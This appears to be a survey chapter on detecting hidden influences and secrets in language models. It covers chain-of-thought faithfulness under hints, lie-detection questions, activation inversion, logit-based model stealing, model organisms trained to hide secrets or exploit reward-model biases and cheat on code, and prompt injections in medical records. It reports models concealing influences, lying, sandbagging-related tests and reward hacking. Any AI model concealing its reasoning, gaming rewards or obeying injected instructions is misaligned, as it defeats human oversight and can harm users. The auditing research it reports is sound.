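Outsiders cannot read or change the activations of most commercial models, but they can choose the prompts. If two prompts differ only in a single clue, and the model's answer changes more often than chance would explain, the clue influenced the answer whether or not the model mentions it. Researchers also design inputs to expose an earlier lie, to find out what a direction in the model's activations responds to, or to test whether a readout of confidence is reliable. Other inputs get a model to reveal secrets that researchers planted in it, or make a test look more like ordinary use.

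### Hints that models follow without mentioning

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. Five hints added text: an attribution of the answer to a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had given it in an earlier conversation, a metadata tag containing it, a statement that an automated grader expected it, and a statement that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to position A and rarely had any effect.

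A hint counts as influential if the model's answer changes to the hinted option. The five text hints were influential in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint. It classified 69.7% as doing so, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had almost no relation to this rate.

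These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method, which accepted any chain of thought with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet (%) | Acknowledged, phrases and panel (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Professor | 53.9 | 97.3 |
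| Metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Automated grader | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor hint has the highest rate by one method and the second-lowest by the other. A model can mention the professor and still present the answer as its own conclusion. A phrase search would count that response, but a judge that looks for reliance on the hint would not. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

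By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a reader who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning.

Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning do seem to disclose more in their chains of thought. In an earlier test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a clue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Closed models also leave hints unmentioned. When *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added wrong hints to medical questions, Claude gave the hinted answer in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

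Some answers change by chance, and a chance switch to the hinted option looks just like concealment, because the model has no influence to report. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, correct for this:

excess = share of runs that follow the hint without acknowledging it − share that choose the same option with no hint

They tested 11 models, each on 60 science questions that it answered correctly at least half the time. This filter matters because a model that does not know the answer has good reason to take a hint. With the wrong answer in a metadata tag, the excess was positive for every model, ranging from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it concealed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was average in concealing them, while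 GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and concealed the largest share.

Dhoot and colleagues also used hints that require a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. This gives 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. With such hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it fell close to the no-hint baseline for most models, and GPT-5.5's excess over that baseline dropped to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always wrote out the calculation.

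One explanation is that a model has to write down any calculation too long for a single pass. If so, a chain of thought should be most reliable where the hidden influence requires difficult reasoning. But the experiment cannot distinguish a model that cannot decode a hint from one that is less likely to follow the hint after working through it. Models also tended to write out calculations they could do without writing, so what they disclose depends partly on a tendency that further training could change.

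Training changed how OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, handled simple hints. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed 19% of them and concealed about 43% of those it followed. It often noted that its own calculation disagreed with the metadata, then chose the hinted option anyway. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it followed only 15% but concealed about 57% of those, and it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted option.

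### Does an omitted hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer, so an explanation that omits the hint may still describe reasoning the model used. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so these chains of thought had contributed to the answers even though they left out the hint.

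They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. For one small Gemma model, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

The figure is less encouraging for monitoring. If each sample has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. But a monitor normally reads only the one chain of thought that the model produced, so it would miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra samples also made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker. The objection shows that an omission is weak evidence about the rest of the reasoning, but it doesn't make the omitted influence easier to find.

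### Changing one attribute or one word

In hint tests, researchers plant a clue that they already suspect will influence the model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. They had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and proposed attributes that might affect the decisions. The researchers then used a language model to write two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without.

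Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either response. Over 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of responses.

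A single pair like this proves little, since a model may change its mind over any small edit. The evidence comes from the imbalance between the two directions of change. Suppose that adding the attribute turns b rejections into approvals and c approvals into rejections. McNemar's test uses

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If b were 225 and c were 132, the difference would be 93 applications, or 3.7% of 2,500. χ² would be 24, far more than chance would produce, yet more than a third of the changed decisions would have gone the other way. The test can therefore show that an attribute affects a model's decisions overall without showing that it determined the decision on a particular application.

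Most of the effects were similar in size. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, and several models favoured names associated with Black applicants by about 3. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any such systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. The method also relies on a language model to change one attribute and nothing else. The researchers filtered out faulty rewrites, but some implausible ones remained.

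In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered the model's own output instead of the question. While 19 open models answered simple questions, Cetoli replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and let them continue. Cetoli measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote next. Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but wrote that a word had been switched in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. Some models invented a cause, such as a typo in the user's question.

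The rise in surprisal shows that the odd word affected the models' predictions, but not that they represented it as tampering, because strange text is harder to continue whoever wrote it. The replacements also continued through the rest of each reply, which garbled any of the models' attempts to explain them.

### Yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie

Asking a model whether it has just lied rarely works, and GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Twenty-four were about lying in general, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", and ten were factual. The other 14 had no clear answer, such as "Please pick randomly between yes and no. Which do you choose?"

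After each question, the researchers reset the conversation to the suspected lie so that one answer could not affect the next. A logistic classifier takes the 48 answers, coded as ones and zeros, and estimates the probability that the model had lied. It works like a linear probe, but uses answers instead of activations. The training data came from 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers by GPT-3.5. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions.

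In a second version, the researchers used the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which captures small shifts that do not change the answer. These are its AUROCs when each classifier used only one group of questions:

| Test | Questions about lying | Factual | No clear answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions for GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about one topic only | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
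| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Other models fine-tuned to lie | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Factual questions detect lying well when a model that has lied once is likely to lie again about anything, but much less well when it lies only about one topic or to achieve one goal. The ambiguous questions are more promising because even a careful liar has no obvious honest-looking answer to give, though they failed to detect lies that agree with the user. Pacchiardi and colleagues could not explain why the ambiguous questions work.

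The classifier seems to detect a tendency to keep lying more than the lie itself. Its output correlated strongly with how often the model lied afterwards (r = 0.84 to 0.96). It raised false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet done so, and it missed lies when the model had since been told to be truthful. It did not flag a false statement that the researchers attributed to an honest model, so it does not simply detect false text. The best alarm threshold also varied between settings, and choosing it requires labelled lies.

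Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested that developers with access to activations could use the questions from their paper as a baseline or combine them with probes. The nearest later comparison of text with activations is *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026), which studies reliance on hints. Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to exploit hints. The hints were correct answers, so a monitor could not identify reliance just by noticing a wrong answer. It had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

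When a model wrote out its chain of thought, a language model fine-tuned to read that text detected whether a hint had changed the answer with an AUROC of 0.89 on mathematics problems from a new dataset. A probe on the answer's activations had an AUROC of 0.91. On new commonsense questions, the text monitor fell to 0.64 and the probe to 0.76. The text seems to contain less evidence of the hint's influence on commonsense questions because the model can easily write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. In the main mathematics dataset, by contrast, the answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the hint had changed it, but in only 4% of the others.

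This suggests that activations add the most information when the visible text fits both explanations. It does not show how fixed follow-up questions would compare with a probe on the same lies, because the answers to those questions are new text that may reveal more than the original answer.

### Searching for text that excites an internal direction

Researchers who have found a direction in a model's activations can look for text that activates it strongly. They usually run a large collection of texts through the model and read the ones that activate the direction most. This works only if the collection contains suitable text. A search that changes a prompt token by token can find prompts that activate the direction more strongly, but these may be jumbles of tokens that reveal little about what activates it in ordinary language.

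De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write such text. Their MAEM, short for maximally-activating example metamodel, starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction v at a placeholder token, in the same way as an Activation Oracle, and writes a text x. The score is

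s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. The cosine is 1 if the activation points exactly along v and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Taking the maximum means that one token in the text is enough.

The MAEM first learns from pairs of directions and real texts, which teaches it to write readable examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for high scores, with a small penalty for length. The texts stayed fluent even though the reward does not measure fluency. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, gave their tokens slightly higher probabilities than it gave the tokens of the real passages whose activations they were meant to reproduce. It is unknown how much more training it would take for the texts to degrade.

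The method also works for features of a sparse autoencoder, because a feature's activity depends directly on the cosine:

activity = max(0, ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(w, h) + b)

Suppose ‖w‖‖h‖ is 10, b is −2 and the feature counts as active above 1.6. A text with a cosine of 0.3 gives an activity of 1, which is too low, while a cosine of 0.5 gives 3. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features from an autoencoder that they had not used in training. With eight texts per feature, the MAEM activated 89% of them. For about 30%, its texts produced a stronger response than any found in a collection of 10 million tokens. The MAEM failed to activate 6.5% of the features even with 64 attempts.

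Anyone with the original model can check an example by running the text through it once (a forward pass), without inserting v, and calculating the cosine between the model's activations and v. If the cosine is high, the text excites the direction, regardless of how the MAEM produced it. An explanation from a natural language autoencoder can't be checked this directly.

The check tests only whether the text activates the direction, so the reader still has to work out why. One prompt began "The large mammal whose name rhymes with 'chair' appears on the state flag of". Given the activation at its last token, the MAEM wrote about a brown bear on a state flag. The text mentions both the unstated "bear" and the flag, and the score does not show how much each contributed. Across 92 such prompts, the MAEM's texts named the unstated step 50% of the time, compared with 81.5% for an autoencoder's longer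 explanations.

The MAEM's examples can also be too alike. When a language model described features from MAEM texts, its descriptions matched only 38% of other passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. For steering vectors, MAEM texts worked better than real passages. A judge choosing among ten concepts picked the right one 95.8% of the time from MAEM texts and 61.4% from real passages. The MAEM is therefore good at finding a direction's central theme but worse at showing the range of texts that activate it.

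The features the method could not activate were often rare or dependent on position. It failed on 29% of features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not specify the context in which such a feature activates. If they are right, other methods that read one direction at a time will fail on the same features.

### Testing confidence readouts with altered images

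Crafted inputs can also test the readouts. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Developers may want to read such a model's confidence from its output probabilities or hidden states so they can pass doubtful answers to a person. The researchers looked for slight changes to an image that change the confidence but leave the answer exactly the same.

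The tests covered seven readouts on four models and three sets of questions, for a total of 84 combinations. On unaltered images, the typical AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers was 0.72 to 0.83. On altered images, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations, so the readouts tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to correct ones. Training probes to withstand the alterations made the probes less informative.

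This was a worst case, because the search used the models' internals and the correct answers. But it shows that the same answer can come with very different confidence scores. A readout that works on ordinary images may be unreliable on images chosen to distort it.

### What logits reveal about a model's width

A model's output scores also contain information about its architecture, because they are the product of the unembedding matrix W and the final vector h:

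logits = W h

Consider a toy model with five tokens and a final vector of only two numbers. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Final vector (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, −2 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, −5 |

Someone who sees only the logits can find that C equals 2B − A in all five columns. Three unrelated lists of five numbers would almost never satisfy an equation like this. These do because any vector of two numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves the combination. The logits for every further prompt will also be a combination of A and B, so the number of independent lists, called the rank, is two, which is the hidden width.

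For a real model, the observer collects the logits from many prompts as the columns of a matrix L. If H contains the corresponding final vectors, then L = WH, so the rank of L cannot exceed the model's width d. The rank equals d if there are enough prompts and the model uses all its dimensions. Because of rounding errors, the extra columns are never exact combinations of the others, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction.

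Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The method gave a width of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, whose actual width is 2,048. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but the method gave 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services did not return complete logits, but some returned enough partial information to reconstruct them. Carlini and colleagues confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's older ada and babbage models. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated a width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to them.

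Logits alone do not identify the hidden vectors. For any invertible matrix G,

WH = (WG)(G⁻¹H)

so a model with different weights and different final vectors could produce exactly the same logits. In the toy model, doubling the first number of every final vector and halving the first column of W would change nothing that the observer sees. The rank gives the number of dimensions but not what any of them represents.

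A model's set of possible logits is distinctive enough to identify it. Finlayson and colleagues propose that customers use this set to check which model a service is running and to detect unannounced updates.

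## Tests on models with a known secret

If a lens lists "fraud" while a model writes code, researchers usually can't check whether the model was planning to deceive anyone. They therefore test their methods on models whose secret they know, often because they trained the model to have it. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Researchers can use them to compare black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which also use activations. Black-box methods have done better in most comparisons so far, but no method has been best on every kind of secret.

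### Three models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they have it:

| Model | What it knows | What an auditor must guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo (Gemma 2 9B) | a word such as "gold", for which it gives hints | the word, in one guess |
| User Gender (Gemma 2 9B) | whether the user is a man or a woman | the gender, in one guess |
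| Secret Side Constraint (Llama 3.3 70B) | an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | the instruction, in five guesses |

The training data never states the Taboo word or the user's gender, so the models have to infer them from examples, such as advice that only makes sense for a woman. To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers tested them on tasks that require knowing the secret. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt revealed it.

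The auditor is a smaller language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It receives one prompt, the reply and the output of one method, then guesses the secret. For Taboo and User Gender, the score is how often the guess is right. For the encoded instruction, GPT-4 rates how close each of five guesses comes, and the score is the best rating. The researchers chose an auditor that cannot decode the instruction on its own, because otherwise it could read the secret in the prompt.

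The most successful black-box method was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A related method has the model write the user's next message. The model learned to hide its secret when writing as the assistant, but may not hide it when writing as the user.

On the white-box side, Cywiński and colleagues used the logit lens and SAEs at a middle layer. They also added random noise to the activations, a variant of the test for sandbagging that adds noise to the weights. An SAE may have hundreds of active features on one prompt, so they ranked each feature f by

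score(f) = average activity of f × ln(1 / d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large corpus on which f is active. Suppose a punctuation feature has an average activity of 3 and is active on half of all tokens. It scores 3 × 0.69, or about 2.1. A feature for women's clothing with an average activity of 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 6.9, so it ranks higher.

With ordinary prompts, the lens and SAE readouts improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same readouts from the original models did not help, except for a small gain on the encoded instruction, which the original Llama can partly decode. The useful signal therefore came from what the models had learned about their secrets.

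When the prompt asked for the secret directly, writing the user's message and prefilling let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time on User Gender and the encoded instruction. Lenses and SAEs also helped there, but less. On Taboo, no single method worked well, because training had strongly suppressed the secret word. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language worked noticeably better.

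Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations at that moment may not contain it. An auditor trying to read a secret from activations should therefore give the model a task that uses the secret rather than ask about it directly.

Noise produced only small gains, mostly from less coherent replies that revealed a clue, such as a gendered emoji. This experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that noise disrupts concealment before it disrupts knowledge. Lists of words helped the auditor more than descriptions of SAE features did. This may reflect the choice of secrets more than the usefulness of SAEs, since a single word is an ideal target for a lens.

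### Censored models

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate facts about politically sensitive topics, which gives researchers a case of concealment they did not have to construct themselves. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters. These models often answer questions about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs falsely but occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

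The test has 90 questions on 12 topics. The researchers built a list of facts for each question by sampling 20 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model. This produced more than 1,500 facts. A language model then judged whether each Qwen answer mentioned a fact, contradicted it or left it out.

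Three methods worked best: having the model continue plain text without chat formatting, starting the prompt with 16 questions and truthful answers, and fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Ten ordinary answers from the smaller model together revealed 26% of the facts, while ten from its fine-tuned version revealed 73%. The fine-tuning data did not mention the censored topics, so the model must already have known the facts. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. No method eliminated false answers.

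It is less clear that these methods make a model honest. Filling the prompt with random chat or fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions also increased truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods only weaken the censorship.

Having the model write the user's message reliably exposed the planted secret in User Gender, but it made the Qwen models' answers less honest than normal. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. The larger one often finished the user's question and then gave the censored answer.

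The researchers also tested whether they could tell Qwen's false answers from its true ones. The simplest approach was to show Qwen its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. Asking Qwen to confess was less reliable, and the 8-billion-parameter model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

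They compared this with a linear probe trained on 306 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same statement, but one follows an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe performed as well as the prompted classification on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. It still worked on material very different from its training texts, which is good evidence that the models represent something about the truth of their censored answers. The transfer was not entirely blind, because the researchers used ten questions on the censored topics to help choose the probe's training prompt.

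The probe's main advantage here was that it took less compute, since it does not have to generate any text. It might add more for a model that also lies when grading its own answers, which these models mostly did not do. SAEs added little. Most of the features that Casademunt and colleagues inspected responded to words already in the text, and they found no convincing evidence that SAEs revealed the suppressed facts.

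### Searching for a hidden goal

Finding a hidden goal is harder than finding a fact, because the auditor has to trace many odd behaviours to one cause. Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model to test this kind of search in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and errors in those scores can teach the language model bad habits. The researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. The model also exploited biases that the further training had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

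Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. They used SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to an agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model, use tools and write a report. To succeed, the report had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and establish that the model knew its behaviour exploited documented flaws in reward models.

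Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found a reference to "known reward model biases". These references were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

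SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents. In earlier work on the same model, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents but failed with one trained without them. An SAE may therefore work partly as a search tool for its own training data.

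Searching the actual training data could be even more effective. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and NLAs did not help them. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they expected the problem to be in the later data. Having an NLA raised these agents' success rate.

The NLA result depends on some choices that would be hard to make for an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model.

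The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. It may have supplied that knowledge itself when an activation only hinted at it. This weakens the evidence that the activation contained the goal, though it matters little to an auditor who can make the same copy and only wants to find the goal. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the knowledge came from the activations or the verbalizer.

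### When a good clue does not help

A single model with a single goal is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, while others subtly favour Russia in policy discussions or give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

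| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs in which a guess was right (%) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 35.5 |
| a second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0 |
| a second model sets up user messages for the target to write | 53.2 |
| a second model writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6 |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

These methods depended on the second model's help. When the agent had to write its own texts, openings or user messages, they did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue plain text, the agent never tried it.

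White-box tools were useful on some models but never matched the best black-box tools. In one group of models, all sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with Activation Oracles and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

In other cases the tool found the right clue but the agent could not use it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE listed features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty hindered the agent, because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent spent its time on these. A white-box tool's score therefore depends on how well the agent interprets its output, and a better agent could change the ranking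 of the tools.

### Reading the Jacobian lens before the model replies

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also applied its Jacobian lens to the model that exploits reward-model biases. The researchers checked whether "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the reply. Both appeared consistently, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and most often on requests that trigger one of the biases, such as a recipe for banana bread. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden goal. Neither appeared when the researchers used the logit lens on the model with the hidden goal.

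Another model was trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and learned to cheat during later reinforcement learning on such tasks. Safety training then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a clean baseline and to a version of the model from each of these three stages.

One request was for a function that checks credit-card numbers. The researchers made each reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that token. It listed words such as "code" and "request" in the baseline, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the other three versions. Across all 40 requests, words suggesting deception were frequent in those three versions and almost absent from the baseline. The signal did not appear on requests that did not involve code, so an auditor who made only such requests would have missed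 it.

The paper interprets these words as a representation of deceptive intent, but they were already common after the model was trained on the documents and before it was rewarded for cheating. The lens may only have shown then that the model had learned to associate code with cheating. The words became more frequent during reinforcement learning and less frequent after safety training, which is better evidence that they track the model's tendency to cheat.

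### Hidden instructions in medical records

A secret can also be in the prompt. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material a model will process, and the model follows it without telling the user. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested whether verbalized activations reveal such instructions in medical tasks. They used Gemma 3 27B and the NLA Anthropic released for it.

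Some hidden instructions told Gemma to leave illnesses out of a summary. Others told it to recommend the blood-pressure drug nifedipine, along with aspirin, while appearing neutral. The instruction was either disguised as institutional guidance or presented as a forged system message. It came with one of 50 hospital discharge letters or 19 medical images. Another language model then looked for signs of manipulation in the NLA's explanations and, separately, in Gemma's answer, without seeing the original input:

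| Instruction | Input | Form | Flagged from explanations | Flagged from answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| omit illnesses | letter | guidance | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| omit illnesses | letter | forged message | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| omit illnesses | image | guidance | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| omit illnesses | image | forged message | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| recommend drug | letter | guidance | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
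| recommend drug | letter | forged message | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| recommend drug | image | guidance | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| recommend drug | image | forged message | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

Without a hidden instruction, the judge flagged at most 2 of 50 letters or 1 of 19 images from either source.

The contrast in the last row depends heavily on who reads the answers. Two physicians, who also did not see the input, flagged an average of 74% of the same answers, close to the 79% that the judge flagged from the explanations. Most of the gap between 15 and 4 therefore arises because the automated judge missed signs that the physicians noticed. The explanations' advantage is more convincing for omitted illnesses, where the physicians flagged almost none of the answers. A reassuring summary looks normal without the patient's record, although a clinician with the record might notice what was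 missing.

The judge flagged the smallest share of explanations for the most effective attack. With the forged message in a letter, Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers, but the judge flagged only 7 of the explanations. In the images, the same form of attack produced the recommendation in 9 of 19 cases, and the judge flagged 15. At least six of the flagged answers therefore did not recommend the drug, so how visible an instruction is in the explanations seems to be a poor guide to how strongly it affects the answer.

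When Hauke and colleagues repeated the letter tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the explanations again revealed almost every instruction to omit illnesses. But the judge flagged 6 of 50 explanations for the forged message about the drug, the same number as without any instruction. The judge's prompt also described the general types of attack in the study, so the results do not show how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack.

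In a smaller experiment, Gemma refused 14 of 20 clearly unsafe medical requests. For 11 of those 14, the explanations expressed a safety concern while Gemma was still reading the request. They expressed none for 20 harmless requests. The concern also appeared for the unsafe requests that Gemma went on to fulfil, so a monitor could use it to identify risky requests but not to predict a refusal.

### Are planted secrets easier to find?

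The main objection to tests on model organisms is that training may store a planted secret more simply than a natural one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong evidence for this in 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

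δⱼ = average of (h_trained,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Although the texts were unrelated to the secrets, δ often revealed the subject of what a model had learned. This suggests that training had affected the models on unrelated prompts too. One model had learned false facts about baking, and adding δ to its activations made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and reading its δ with Patchscopes produced the word "cat".

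Agents with these readouts identified the general subject of training for 91% of the models after at most five questions. Agents that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input. When they undid the change along δ, all three models they tested became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into narrow training removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the false facts less well.

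Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In the first draft of their study, white-box methods were unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word. The researchers retrained the Taboo and User Gender models with ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret. Lenses and SAEs still helped in most settings after this change, so at least part of their success does not depend on the artefact.

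AuditBench shows that the usefulness of white-box tools depends on how the model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behaviour through documents that describe it and others through conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With the weaker method, white-box tools raised the agent's average success on the document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. With the stronger method, the tools lowered success by almost 4 percentage points on both groups.

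This fits the objection but does not show that simple storage is the cause. The best black-box tool also did far better on document-trained models, reaching 86.6% with the weaker method. Those models are easier to audit by any means, perhaps because they were trained on explicit descriptions of their own behaviour. A planted secret can therefore make black-box methods, too, look better than they are.

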